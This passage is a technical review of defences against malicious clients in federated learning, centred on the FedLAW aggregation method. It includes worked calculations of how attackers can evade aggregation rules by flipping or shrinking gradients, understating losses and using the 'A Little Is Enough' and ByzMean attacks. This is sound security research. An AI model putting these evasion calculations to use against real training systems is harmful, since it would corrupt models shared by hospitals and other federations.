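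The 2023 comparison by Li and colleagues shows how much these defences can weaken when data differ between clients. They used 20 clients, five of them malicious. In their heterogeneous setting, some clients had no examples of certain classes. They also tested their own defence, ClippedClustering, which clips long vectors, divides clients into two groups by cosine similarity and averages the larger group. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under sign flipping, except in the "no attack" column.

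| Rule | Similar data, 1 local step | Heterogeneous data, 1 step, no attack | Heterogeneous data, 1 step | Similar data, 50 steps | Heterogeneous data, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57.6% | 81.2% | 26.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 65.2% | 10.0% | 17.5% | 70.4% | 23.3% |
| Geometric median | 65.3% | 17.1% | 19.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 68.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 73.9% | 48.6% |
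| Trimmed mean | 68.5% | 81.0% | 10.0% | 66.5% | 48.0% |
| Centred clipping | 15.8% | 53.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| ClippedClustering | 77.9% | 76.8% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 24.3% |

With similar data and a single local step, every rule except centred clipping did better than the plain average. With heterogeneous data and one step, only ClippedClustering did. Krum and the coordinate-wise median performed at chance even without an attack, while plain averaging could reach 81% accuracy.

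With 50 local steps, the attackers used gradient ascent, which can produce very long updates. The plain average failed completely, while the median and trimmed mean, which limit the effect of extreme values, kept some accuracy even on heterogeneous data. Clipping also made a large difference to the clustering method. Without it, accuracy stayed at 10% on similar data, perhaps because long enough updates can ruin the model if attackers join the larger group in even one round.

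Bucketing is meant to make honest submissions more alike. The server divides clients into small groups, averages the submissions within each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. This can weaken the defence when there are few clients. If a server randomly pairs ten clients, four of them malicious, two thirds of the pairs will contain an attacker on average. In the CIFAR-10 test by Benjamin and colleagues, adding random bucketing to centred clipping lowered the F1 score from 0.62 to 0.02.

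A server that removes every attacker still loses some information about the data they hold. Xu and colleagues show that if no client's true gradient differs from the overall gradient by more than κ, removing a malicious fraction δ of clients shifts the average gradient by at most δκ/(1 − δ), apart from noise. This bound is a quarter of κ when 20% of clients are malicious and two thirds of κ when 40% are.

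A defence can also reduce accuracy more than the attack does. Benjamin and colleagues tested FedSECA on FedISIC, a set of skin-lesion images divided among six clients by hospital. FedAvg scored 0.77 without an attack and 0.53 under inner product manipulation, while FedSECA scored 0.51 and 0.46. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that FedSECA discards small gradient entries that are needed to tell similar lesions apart.

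Li and colleagues used the *Blades* benchmark to run about 1,500 trials of six defences, including SignGuard and both kinds of median. They concluded that earlier studies may have overrated these defences by testing them in too few settings.

In 2025, Karakulev and colleagues proposed another distance-based method, which estimates the probability that each client is honest. The server computes an average, gives less weight to clients far from it, and repeats until the weights stop changing. The server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. They report that the method consistently matched the best existing defences, including when attackers behaved honestly in some rounds. But they tested flips with λ = 4, which are easier to detect by distance. In the distance example, such a flip lies about 21.2 from an honest vector, three times as far as two honest vectors lie from each other,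 so these results are weak evidence that the method would catch a plain flip.

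## Learning client weights from losses and gradient alignment together

FedLAW uses both the reported losses and the submitted gradients. Parsa and colleagues released it in November 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. The server learns the aggregation weights while it trains the model. It lowers a client's weight if the client's loss is high or its gradient points against the weighted average of the other clients' gradients.

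### One objective for the model and the weights

FedAvg minimises the weighted loss Σ w_i f_i(θ) with fixed weights. FedLAW minimises the same sum over both the model's parameters and the weights. The weights obey the same limits as in FedLAW-BSUM, the loss-only version, including the cap t on each weight and the limit of s clients. Without these limits, the server could lower the sum by giving all the weight to the client with the lowest loss. The cap and the client limit are compatible only if s × t is at least 1. If the product is exactly 1, the server must give s clients equal weights and the other clients zero.

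FedLAW and FedLAW-BSUM differ in how they choose the weights. FedLAW-BSUM takes a provisional step with the old weights and treats the resulting model as fixed while it picks new ones. FedLAW allows for the fact that different weights would have produced a different model. It minimises

Φ(w) = Σ w_i f_i(θ_k − αGw)

Here G is a matrix with one column for each client's gradient, so Gw is the weighted average gradient. The weights appear twice in this formula. Raising a client's weight makes its own loss count for more, and it also moves the model further in the direction that client proposed, which changes the loss of every client. By the product rule, the rate at which Φ changes with w_i is

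f_i(θ̃) − α⟨g_i, Σ w_j g̃_j⟩

where θ̃ is the trial model that the current weights produce and g̃_j is client j's gradient on it. FedLAW-BSUM uses only the loss, f_i(θ̃). The alignment term appears in FedLAW because the weights also determine the model step. If a client's gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new gradients, giving that client more weight should lower everyone's loss.

For a small step and honest gradients, Φ(w) is approximately the weighted loss on the current model minus α‖Gw‖². The server therefore looks for a group of clients with low losses and a long average gradient, so their gradients point in mostly the same direction. Six identical gradients of length 1 have an average of length 1, but flipping one of them reduces the average's length to 0.67 and its square to 0.44. Parsa and colleagues rewrite this squared length in terms of the distances between pairs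 of gradients, which links their method to distance-based rules such as Krum.

Reversing the sign of every gradient leaves ‖Gw‖² unchanged. A large norm for the averaged gradient therefore shows that clients agree, but not that they agree on the right direction. This means FedLAW needs an honest majority, like most rules that compare gradients with one another.

### A round of FedLAW

Each update of the model takes six steps:

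1. The server sends out the model θ_k, and each client returns its gradient g_i.
2. The server averages the gradients with its current weights and takes a trial step to θ̃.
3. It sends the trial model to the clients, and each returns its loss f_i and a new gradient g̃_i on that model.
4. The server gives each client a score.
5. It keeps the s clients with the highest scores and turns their scores into weights.
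6. It goes back to θ_k and takes the real step, using the original gradients and the new weights.

In matrix form, the scores are h = w + αβGᵀG̃w − βf. For a single client this becomes

h_i = w_i + αβ⟨g_i, Σ w_j g̃_j⟩ − βf_i

A client's score is its current weight, plus an alignment term that can be positive or negative, minus a term for its loss. The step size is β for the weights and α for the model.

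To turn the scores into weights, the server adds the same number to every selected client's score and limits the results to between zero and t, choosing the number so that the weights sum to one. If t is 0.5, for example, scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 become weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Parsa and colleagues prove that this gives the permitted weights closest to the scores, even though the limit on the number of clients makes the problem non-convex.

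### Breaking the tie between ten clients

The ten-client example in which loss-only weighting failed shows what the alignment term adds. This calculation, like the other small examples below, is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Four of the ten clients flip their gradients. With equal weights, the trial step takes the model from θ = 1 to 0.98, where all ten report a loss of 0.4802.

On the trial model, the honest clients' new gradient is 0.98, the attackers submit −0.98, and the average is 0.196. An honest client's original gradient of 1 therefore has an alignment of 0.196 with the average, and an attacker's −1 has an alignment of −0.196. Multiplying by the step size of 0.1 gives these scores:

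| | Current weight | Alignment part | Loss part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | 0.1 | +0.0196β | −0.4802β | 0.1 − 0.4606β |
| Attacker | 0.1 | −0.0196β | −0.4802β | 0.1 − 0.4998β |

The honest clients' scores are higher by 0.0392β, so all six rank above the attackers however small β is. A server with s set to 6 therefore removes all four attackers in the first round. The six honest clients then share the weight equally, and the model moves to 0.90, whereas FedAvg would only reach 0.98.

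### Where alignment does not help

When clients hold different data, a flipped gradient can be identical to an honest one. In the earlier two-group example, this happens at θ = 0.5, where all ten clients submit a gradient of 0.5.

The trial model is at 0.45, and the average of the new gradients is 0.49. Since all ten original gradients are the same, every client gets the same alignment bonus, 0.0245β, and only the losses separate the two groups. The honest clients report lower losses on the trial model, so their scores are higher by 0.05β and the server removes the attackers.

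The two signals can also conflict. If the model starts at θ = 1.5, loss-only weighting at first keeps all four attackers. At that point the alignment part favours the honest clients by 0.137β, but the losses favour the attackers by 0.93β, so FedLAW also keeps all four attackers at first.

In this example, alignment hardly changes the first selection. A loss-only server that starts with equal weights removes the attackers if the model starts below about 0.551. For FedLAW, the threshold is about 0.557. The losses dominate because only the alignment part is multiplied by the step size.

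The balance changes when clients submit longer vectors, because the alignment gap grows with the square of the vectors' length. Parsa and colleagues use a step size of 0.01. If clients with identical data submit gradients of length 1 and 40% of them use plain flips, the alignment gap is equivalent to a loss difference of 0.004. That is less than the typical spread they measured in honest clients' losses on CIFAR-10, which was about 0.01. If the vectors are ten times as long, the gap is equivalent to 0.4, much larger than the spread. Their clients train for three epochs before reporting, which should make the vectors much longer than a single gradient.

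Attackers also benefit from sending longer gradients, because the server's reference is an average that includes them. Suppose the four attackers in the ten-client example flip their gradients with λ = 4. The average gradient is then 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and the trial model moves uphill to 1.1. Because the average now points in the attackers' direction, the alignment part adds 0.44β to each attacker's score and subtracts 0.11β from each honest client's. The server keeps the four attackers and two honest clients, and the model moves to 1.23, compared with 1.10 under FedAvg.

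The server would avoid this mistake if it evaluated the objective directly for every group of six clients. The loss after the step would be 0.405 for the six honest clients and 0.76 for the group with four attackers. The server goes wrong because the score only estimates the effect of a small change to the current weights. Clipping every vector to the honest length first prevents this failure, because it reduces the attackers' vectors to plain flips and the server then removes all four attackers.

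At θ = 1.5 in the two-group example, however, even minimizing the objective exactly would select the wrong clients. The six honest clients would have an average loss of 0.91, while four attackers and two honest clients would have an average of 0.44 because the attackers' losses are so low.

### Why early choices tend to last

A client's score includes its current weight, so clients the server has already selected have an advantage over those it has dropped. With 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, the server keeps 120 clients with an average weight of 0.0083. Parsa and colleagues searched for β between 0.0001 and 0.01. At β = 0.01, a dropped client with no weight can overtake a typical selected one only if its loss and alignment together are better by 0.83. At β = 0.0001, the required difference is 83, far more than typical training losses of around 1.

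A wrongly selected client can still lose weight gradually if the cap leaves room for unequal weights, but this can be slow. Suppose the server in the ten-client example doesn't know how many attackers there are, so it allows all ten clients to have some weight. With β = 0.01, the attackers' weights fall from 10% each to only about 9.4% over all of training. The alignment gap depends on the size of the gradients, so it shrinks as the model approaches the minimum. In this example, the fixed limit on the number of clients removes the attackers, and learning the weights gradually contributes very little.

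Parsa and colleagues argue that FedLAW corrects early mistakes by itself, because an attacker that temporarily gains weight should make its misaligned gradient more visible in the next round. But the score they use in this argument leaves out the weight the attacker has already gained. The extra weight also pulls the average gradient towards the attackers. When clients are identical and the attackers send plain flips, raising the attackers' combined weight from 40% to 45% halves the average gradient, which halves the alignment gap.

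Their experiments suggest that the weights settle early. On CIFAR-10, they typically stabilised within 20 rounds, and later updates had a negligible effect. This is good if the server has picked the right clients by then.

Parsa and colleagues also varied β on MNIST with 40% of clients flipping labels and q = 0.9. Accuracy was above 86% for every tested value from 0.00063 to 0.01. Below that range it fell to between 82% and 85% and varied more from run to run, with standard deviations of up to 6.6 percentage points. This is consistent with the server correcting its first selection more slowly when β is small. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy stayed between 54% and 60% without a clear trend. They conclude that FedLAW is robust to the choice of β. The test used flipped labels, which also raise the attackers' losses, so it is weaker evidence about flipped gradients.

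### The resilience theorem

Parsa and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the server's combined gradient stays close to the average honest gradient g. The main conditions are:

- No malicious vector is longer than the longest honest one. The server can enforce this approximately by clipping.
- Malicious clients are a minority. With n clients, b of them malicious, 2b + 2 must be at most n, which allows four attackers among ten clients or 99 among 200.
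- Honest clients' expected losses and gradients differ from one another by limited amounts.
- The gradients change smoothly as the model moves, the noise from random batches has a limit, and the step size is small enough.

With high probability, the expected combined gradient is then within η of g. If η is smaller than the length of g, the expected combined gradient has a positive inner product with g, so a small enough step lowers the honest clients' loss on average. The theorem extends Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience, which assumed that all honest gradients came from the same distribution.

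The distance can be written as

η = √(2b(ε/α + 2H² + R)) + 2bH/√(n − b) + ε_S

Here ε is the average difference between an honest client's expected loss and the honest average, and H is the typical difference between an honest client's expected gradient and g. ε_S is the limit on batch noise, and R contains smaller contributions from noise, curvature and differences in gradient length. None of these terms can be negative.

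The bound is too loose to guarantee much with the values from the experiments. Parsa and colleagues say that ε is typically very small, which reduces the effect of dividing it by the step size α. But on CIFAR-10 they measured an ε of about 0.01, and α is also 0.01, so ε/α is about 1. With 80 malicious clients, that term alone makes η at least √160, or about 12.6. On MNIST, where ε was about 0.04, η is at least 25. The guarantee applies only while the average honest gradient is longer than η, and gradients usually shrink during training.

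Differences between gradients loosen the bound further. Suppose the honest clients form six equal groups whose gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Their average has length 0.41, and H is 0.91. With 80 attackers among 200 clients, η is then at least 30, over 70 times the length of the average gradient. The theorem therefore does not cover FedLAW's good results on very heterogeneous data, and the only support for them is experimental.

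The proof also limits the step size to a maximum proportional to a measure of heterogeneity and noise. In the ten-client example, all the clients have the same data and there is no noise, so that maximum is zero and the theorem does not apply, even though FedLAW removes every attacker in one round.

The theorem also assumes that the server finds the best possible weights in each round, while the algorithm takes only one approximate step towards them. A separate convergence theorem addresses this gap by showing that the weights eventually settle at a critical point of the objective. It also shows that the model ends up near a point where the weighted loss stops falling, with an error that depends on how far the combined gradient is from the honest one. But a critical point may not be the best choice of clients, and the proof requires β to shrink towards zero, which makes the weights settle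 more easily whether or not they are right.

### When the losses are false too

The first theorem assumes that attackers change only their gradients. Parsa and colleagues prove another version for attackers who falsify both gradients and losses. It requires reported losses to be zero or higher, which the server can easily check. An attacker can then gain at most the difference between its true loss and zero.

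The bound keeps the same form, but ε becomes

ε + (b/(n − b)) × m

where m is the average honest loss. With 40% malicious clients, b/(n − b) is two thirds. If honest clients have an average loss of 1, the new term is 0.67, compared with 0.01 for the measured ε on CIFAR-10. This raises the minimum value of η from 12.6 to about 104. The extra term shrinks as honest losses fall, so false losses could do the most harm to the guarantee early in training, when the server makes its first selections.

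### Accuracy against flipped gradients

In the main experiments, which used 200 clients, Parsa and colleagues chose label groups at random and filled each one with malicious clients before moving on to the next. With 40% malicious clients, four of the ten groups consisted entirely of attackers. Parsa and colleagues describe this as one of the hardest cases, and found that FedAvg's accuracy was much lower than when they picked attackers at random.

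The table shows results for flipped gradients with 40% malicious clients. The third column gives the best result among the other defences tested.

| Dataset | FedLAW | Best other defence | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, q = 0.6 | 91.62% | 89.11% | 10.00% |
| MNIST, q = 0.9 | 87.41% | 83.80% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10, q = 0.9 | 59.38% | 56.24% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-100, q = 0.6 | 38.02% | 32.04% | 1.00% |
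| CIFAR-100, q = 0.9 | 18.42% | about 12.9% | 1.00% |

Bulyan was the best of the other defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST at q = 0.9, FedLAW beat Bulyan by 3.6 percentage points. The standard deviations over five runs were 1.4 for FedLAW and 1.8 for Bulyan, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. With only 10% malicious clients, the lead was 1.6 points.

FedLAW's own accuracy on MNIST at q = 0.9 hardly depended on the number of attackers. It was 88.71% with 10% malicious clients and 87.41% with 40%. Most other defences did much worse at 40%, especially when the data were more heterogeneous:

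| MNIST, 40% malicious | q = 0.6 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| FedLAW | 91.62% | 87.41% |
| Bulyan | 89.11% | 83.80% |
| Bulyan with bucketing | 88.44% | 81.44% |
| Trimmed mean | 84.35% | 52.38% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 83.89% | 52.11% |
| Krum | 76.88% | 61.93% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 60.88% | 10.00% |
| Centred clipping | 10.00% | 10.00% |

RFA and centred clipping also diverged on CIFAR-10 at q = 0.9. Tuning may partly explain the result for centred clipping. Parsa and colleagues list clipping limits of 0.1 and 10 and one iteration per round, although repeated iterations can bring the result much closer to the honest gradient. Bulyan came second even though its theoretical guarantee requires fewer than a quarter of the clients to be malicious and the actual share was well above that.

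FedLAW was not always the most accurate method. RFA did better on CIFAR-100 with q = 0.9 and 10% malicious clients. It also did better on MNIST at q = 0.6 under the double attack, in which only half the attackers flip their gradients, reaching 94.29% to FedLAW's 92.39% with 20% malicious clients. When there are few attackers, RFA loses little by keeping them at a reduced weight, whereas FedLAW risks dropping honest clients.

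High overall accuracy can hide poor results on the attackers' classes. At q = 0.9, once the server has removed four whole groups, the remaining clients hold only 6.7% of the images for those four labels, compared with 95.6% for the other six. On MNIST, a model that never recognised the four digits could score at most about 60%, so FedLAW's 87.41% means it learned them reasonably well from very few examples. The CIFAR-10 result is less clear, because a model with 59.38% accuracy could be right on 80% of images from the six common classes and only 28% of those from the other four.

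Parsa and colleagues attribute part of FedLAW's advantage to its unequal weights. They argue that removing attackers leaves some labels underrepresented, and that weights learned from the data can correct for this, while other defences treat all remaining clients alike. But the settings leave little room for correction. With 80 malicious clients, each weight is capped at 1/110, only 9% above an equal share among the 120 selected clients, so the server can shift at most 8.3% of the total weight away from an equal split. The score also lowers the weight of clients with high losses, who often hold the underrepresented labels. FedLAW's advantage more likely comes from better choices about which clients to remove.

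The experiments also don't show how well FedLAW works when attackers are spread across the groups. Losses are then little help in identifying them, so the server would have to rely mostly on alignment. That should work if honest gradients share a strong common direction, as in the ten-client example, but it could fail if gradients from different groups have little in common. The team that designed FedLAW produced all of these results.

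### Which clients the server removed

Parsa and colleagues also checked whether FedLAW removed the right clients. They counted a client as removed if its weight was 0.0001 or less, a fiftieth of an equal share among 200 clients. Recall is the share of malicious clients that FedLAW removed, and precision is the share of removed clients that were malicious.

Against flipped gradients, flipped labels and backdoors, FedLAW's recall was often close to 1 and its precision was typically 0.9 or higher. Results were generally better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Parsa and colleagues suggest that the more complex images may make attackers easier to detect. Together with the accuracy figures, the high recall and precision are good evidence that FedLAW resists flipped gradients by removing the attackers, rather than because the attack did little harm.

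The double attack was harder to detect. On CIFAR-10 with q = 0.9 and 40% malicious clients, recall was 0.899 and precision 0.848. On average, the server missed about 8 of the 80 attackers and removed about 13 of the 120 honest clients. On MNIST with q = 0.6 and 10% malicious clients, recall was only 0.7, so about 6 of the 20 attackers kept their weight. The server classified 94% of clients correctly in that test, but removing nobody would have given 90%.

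Parsa and colleagues consider precision less critical when most clients are honest. But precision can matter a great deal in a small federation, where the server might wrongly remove the only children's hospital. The experiments could not show this problem clearly because each group had 20 clients with similar data, so the others could make up for one removed by mistake.

The detection figures also depend on the server being given the number of attackers. In the experiments, s was the exact number of honest clients, so the server always removed at least as many clients as there were attackers, and its cap allowed at most ten more. It only had to rank the clients correctly, not decide how many to remove.

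### Costs and settings

FedLAW needs two exchanges with every client per model update. Each client downloads two models and uploads two gradients and a loss, so it sends and receives about twice as much data as under FedAvg. In the experiments, clients also trained locally for both exchanges, running six epochs per update instead of three. If a client went offline between the exchanges, the server would have no score for it. This matters less for the hospitals and banks that Parsa and colleagues have in mind than for phones.

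They argue that FedLAW may use only slightly more resources in total than other defences, or even fewer, because it needs fewer updates to reach a given accuracy. When they compared methods after the same number of communication exchanges, FedLAW was more accurate. The saving would depend on how quickly the other defences converge on a given task.

The server itself only computes one weighted average of the new gradients and compares each original gradient with it. For 200 clients this takes 200 inner products, far fewer than comparing every pair would take. But the server has to store every client's original gradient until the second exchange ends. For McMahan and colleagues' larger digit-recognition model, the gradients from 200 clients take up about 1.3 gigabytes.

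The limit s is harder to set outside an experiment. If it were set for only two attackers in the ten-client example, the server would give eight clients equal weights and keep two of the four attackers. The model would move to 0.95 in the first round, half the progress it makes with the right limit. If the limit were set for five attackers, the server would remove all four and one honest client. Losing the honest client does no harm when all clients have the same data, but it could remove a whole class of data when their data differ.

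Parsa and colleagues say that an upper bound on the number of attackers is enough. If the server has no such bound, they suggest starting with s equal to the number of clients and lowering it gradually. In the ten-client example, the server would remove the attackers first, since they have the lowest scores. It would then need a rule for when to stop, or it would go on to remove honest clients.

They also suggest choosing s by cross-validation, which means training with several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data. They used 10% of each dataset as a validation set to choose β and the settings of the other defences. A hospital federation would need clean, representative validation data, as it would for a server-run loss test. It could instead ask the clients to evaluate the models on their own data, but the server would then depend on another set of reports that it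 cannot check.

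## Attackers who adjust their losses or their gradients

An attacker who knows how the server scores clients can understate its loss, shrink the flipped gradient, or submit a vector that looks like an ordinary honest gradient. Each change helps against some defences but makes the attacker easier to catch with others.

### Understating the loss

An attacker can defeat loss-only weighting by slightly understating its loss. In the ten-client example, every client's true loss after the trial step is 0.4802. If the four attackers report 0.4801 instead, the server keeps all four. Against schemes that favour high losses, such as Power-of-Choice, an attacker would overstate its loss. Misreporting doesn't help against a server-run loss test, because the server measures the loss itself.

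FedLAW requires a bigger lie because its score also includes alignment. Parsa and colleagues call this a mimic attack and work out when it succeeds. If all clients start with equal weights, attacker j ranks at least level with honest client i when

f_i − f̂_j ≥ α⟨g_i − v_j, Σ w_l g̃_l⟩

Here f̂_j is the loss the attacker reports and v_j is the vector it submits. The right-hand side is the alignment gap, which is 0.1 × 2 × 0.196 = 0.0392 in the ten-client example. An attacker that reports a loss of 0.4410, 8% below the true loss, therefore ties with the honest clients.

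Suppose all four attackers report 0.44. The server keeps them along with two honest clients, and the model moves uphill from 1 to 1.033. In the next round the attackers can go back to reporting true losses. They now hold two thirds of the weight, so the average gradient points in the same direction as theirs, and this alignment raises their scores. The server keeps the same six clients, and the model's distance from the minimum grows by 3.3% per round.

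Parsa and colleagues expect FedLAW to correct such mistakes in later rounds, but they rely on the resilience theorem to keep the combined gradient pointing in the honest direction. In this example, the combined gradient points in the opposite direction after one round.

### The mimic-misaligned test

Parsa and colleagues tested false losses on MNIST with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, and q = 0.9. Each attacker submitted its flipped gradient plus a random vector of length 0.1, and reported the honest clients' mean loss minus ρ standard deviations, with ρ set to 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

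The attackers' average weight started at 0.005, an equal share. The weight fell to almost nothing by about round 22 when they reported the honest clients' mean loss, and by about round 28 when they reported losses 0.3 or 1 standard deviation lower, a short delay in a run of 200 rounds.

Increasing the lie from 0.3 to 1 standard deviation caused no further delay. This suggests that alignment mostly determined the ranking and that the lies were small compared with what the attackers needed. Honest losses on MNIST differed from their mean by about 0.04 on average, while closing the alignment gap could require a lie ten times as large if clients submit long vectors. An attacker with full knowledge of the system, which the threat model allows, could calculate the gap and understate its loss by that amount. The test did not include such an attacker. Its results cover only the attackers' weights,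 so they don't show how much the delay reduced accuracy.

### Why the outlier filter may miss a group

Parsa and colleagues limited ρ to 1 because they expect the server to filter out bigger lies easily. They say a simple test would catch losses 1.5 to 2 standard deviations below the honest mean. But the server doesn't know the honest mean or standard deviation, so it has to calculate its thresholds from all the reports, including the false ones.

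Suppose six honest clients report losses of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60, and one attacker reports 0.40. The median is 0.54 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.04, so the attacker is 3.5 MADs below the median. A filter with a cut-off of three MADs would catch it. But if four attackers report 0.40, the median falls to 0.51 and the MAD doubles to 0.08. The filter then keeps all four because they are only 1.4 MADs below the median, even though 0.40 is more than four standard deviations below the honest mean.

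A filter based on the ordinary mean and standard deviation has the same weakness. If 40% of clients report the same low value, that value can never be more than 1.22 standard deviations below the mean of all reports, because lowering it further also increases the standard deviation. With 10% malicious clients the maximum is 3, so the filter is more useful when there are few attackers. It works against a single attacker, but it cannot justify the limit on ρ in a test where 40% of clients lie together.

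### Small reversed gradients

*Fall of Empires* introduced inner product manipulation, which also works with a small scaling factor. If every attacker sends the average honest update reversed and shrunk, the plain average suffers little, but rules that look for outliers can fail.

In the earlier distance example, the true gradient g has length 1 and each client's noise has length 5. A malicious vector of −0.1g contains no noise, so it lies √(1.1² + 25), or about 5.12, from each honest vector. Honest vectors lie about 7.07 from one another, so by distance the malicious vector looks more typical than any of them.

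With four such attackers among ten clients, Krum's total is 26 for an attacker and 105 for an honest client, so Krum selects an attacker's update. It does the same with only one attacker, whose total is 183 against 326 for an honest client. Krum then uses −0.1g as the whole update, and the model moves uphill at a tenth of its normal speed. With four attackers, the plain average would still keep 56% of the honest step.

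The coordinate-wise median also fails against this attack. When many clients take part, honest values for each parameter are scattered widely on both sides of zero. If 40% of clients send −0.1g, which is close to zero, their value falls in the middle. The median then returns exactly −0.1g, as does a trimmed mean that drops 40% of the values at each end.

Attackers can also get past Krum without knowing the honest average by shrinking their own flipped gradients, as with λ = 0.6 in the earlier example.

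Shrinking the vector doesn't change its direction. Two honest vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.04, while an honest vector and −0.1g have one of −0.20. A check on angles therefore separates −0.1g from honest vectors more clearly than it separates plain flips, whose cosine similarity with an honest vector is −0.04. SignGuard's lower length limit would also reject −0.1g, which is about 2% as long as an honest vector. An attacker could get past that limit with −0.6g, which would still be closer to honest vectors than they are to one another, but its cosine similarity with them would also be −0.20.

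FedLAW should also handle this attack better than a plain flip, at least when honest clients agree. If the four attackers in the ten-client example send −0.1 instead of −1, the average gradient is longer and the alignment gap rises from 0.039 to 0.058. The attackers would then have to understate their losses by 13% instead of 8%. Parsa and colleagues did not test inner product manipulation, so this calculation cannot be compared with measured accuracy.

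### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg took a different approach in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). Their attackers estimate the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of honest clients' values for each parameter j. They then all submit

v_j = μ_j − zσ_j

The attackers choose z so that enough honest values lie further from the mean than their own. With 80 attackers among 200 clients, a majority is 101 clients, so the attackers need 21 of the 120 honest clients, or 17.5%, to have values beyond theirs. In a normal distribution, 17.5% of values lie more than 0.93 standard deviations below the mean, so z is 0.93. With 20 attackers, they need 81 of the 180 honest clients, and z falls to 0.13.

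Xu and colleagues prove that, if z is small enough and clients hold similar data, the malicious vector can be closer to the average gradient than some honest vectors are. It can also have a higher cosine similarity with that average. The distance example shows both effects, if the vector of standard deviations has length 5 and is at right angles to the true gradient:

| Vector submitted | Distance from an honest vector | Cosine similarity with the true gradient |
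|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7.07 | 0.20 |
| Plain flip | 7.35 | −0.20 |
| Small reversed gradient, −0.1g | 5.12 | −1.00 |
| A Little Is Enough, 40% malicious | 6.84 | 0.21 |

Neither distance nor cosine similarity reveals this attack. A loss test on the server's data might also miss it, because the attacker's vector lowers the loss over one small step about as much as an honest client's does.

The attackers' push does harm because it repeats in the same direction whenever the pattern of standard deviations stays the same, while honest noise changes direction each round and largely cancels. Under plain averaging, the push in this example is δ × z × 5 times as long as the true gradient, or 1.87 times with 40% malicious clients. As the honest gradient shrinks during training, the push matters more, and the model can settle where the two cancel instead of at the minimum.

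The coordinate-wise median makes the push stronger, because the attackers choose z so that their own value becomes the median and the server takes their vector as its update. The table compares the calculated push with the accuracies that Parsa and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 at q = 0.6.

| Malicious fraction | z | Push under FedAvg | Push under the median | FedAvg accuracy | Median accuracy | FedLAW accuracy |
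|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 43.08% | 35.37% | 40.94% |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 40.85% | 14.52% | 36.86% |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 28.25% | 5.18% | 20.33% |
| 40% | 0.93 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 9.01% | 1.00% | 7.51% |

The measured accuracies follow the calculated pushes quite well, although the calculation ignores differences between clients' data. Those differences probably strengthen the attack by increasing the standard deviations from which the attackers build their vector. In *Blades*, Li and colleagues likewise note that the attack works better when honest updates vary widely, especially with heterogeneous data. At q = 0.9, 20% malicious clients reduced the median's accuracy to 2.57%.

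### Are aligned attacks weak?

Parsa and colleagues argue that attacks are inherently weak if they stay close to the average honest gradient, because such gradients cannot move the model far and the cap limits each client's weight. They cite their main tests with the A Little Is Enough attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where even undefended FedAvg did relatively well.

Parsa and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-100 contradict this. With 40% malicious clients and q = 0.6, FedLAW reached 38.02% accuracy under flipped gradients but only 7.51% under A Little Is Enough. In discussing these results, they describe A Little Is Enough as the most challenging attack for all the methods they tested.

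FedAvg, which has no defence, was at chance when 30% of clients flipped their gradients, but still reached 28.25% accuracy when the same share used the subtler attack, A Little Is Enough. That attack did far more damage than gradient flipping to FedLAW, which had reached 40.05% with 30% of clients flipping their gradients.

FedLAW also did worse than FedAvg, which has no defence. When q was 0.6, FedAvg was more accurate at every fraction of malicious clients. When q was 0.9, FedAvg reached 29.16% and FedLAW 16.59% with 20% malicious clients, and the two were level only at 40%, where both were at chance. Centred clipping was also sometimes more accurate than FedLAW, but its results varied greatly, with standard deviations of up to 8 percentage points.

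FedLAW's alignment term may explain why it did worse. In the distance example with 40% malicious clients, the attackers all send the same vector, so their shared push makes up much of the average gradient. An attacker's inner product with that average is about 9.7, while an honest client's is about 1, so FedLAW would rank the attackers first. If all 80 attackers were among the 120 clients it kept, their share of the weight would rise from 40% to at least 67%, and the push would grow from 1.9 to 3.1.

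The cap on each client's weight doesn't prevent this because it limits only individual clients. The cap was 1/110 in the experiments, so 80 attackers could together hold up to 73% of the weight. Parsa and colleagues do not report which clients FedLAW removed under this attack, so this explanation rests on calculation alone. But an inner product with a group's average can be high for attackers because they agree with one another, even when their shared direction is harmful.

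### What can expose the push

Xu and colleagues found when they developed SignGuard that counting the signs of a gradient's entries can reveal the attack. In the distance example, the average gradient for each parameter is only 0.2 standard deviations from zero. Subtracting 0.93 standard deviations makes nearly every entry negative, while about half of an honest client's entries are positive. With 10% malicious clients, z is too small to reverse the signs of the averages, so counting signs would not help, but the shift is also small.

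Averaging each client's vectors over many rounds can also expose the attack, because the consistent push that makes it harmful does not average out. In the distance example, two honest clients' average vectors lie about 0.71 apart after 100 rounds, while the average vector of an attacker that kept z at 0.93 would lie about 4.7 from an honest client's. This assumes that the push keeps the same direction and that honest clients hold similar data.

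In MinMax, another attack in *Blades*, the attackers move away from the honest average until their greatest distance from an honest client equals the greatest distance between two honest clients. In the distance example, this corresponds to a z of 1 regardless of the number of attackers. With 10% malicious clients, the push under FedAvg is 0.5, about eight times as strong as under A Little Is Enough.

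### Mixed and changing attacks

Attackers can also split into two groups. In ByzMean, designed by Xu and colleagues, one group sends a vector of its choice and the other chooses its vectors so that the average of all submissions equals the first group's vector. In the ten-client example, two attackers could send −0.5 and the other two −5. Together with six honest gradients of 1, these average −0.5. If the server limited vector length, it would reject or shorten the −5 vectors, and the average would no longer be −0.5. The first group could instead use A Little Is Enough, so that its vectors still look ordinary after the server has rejected or shortened the second group's.

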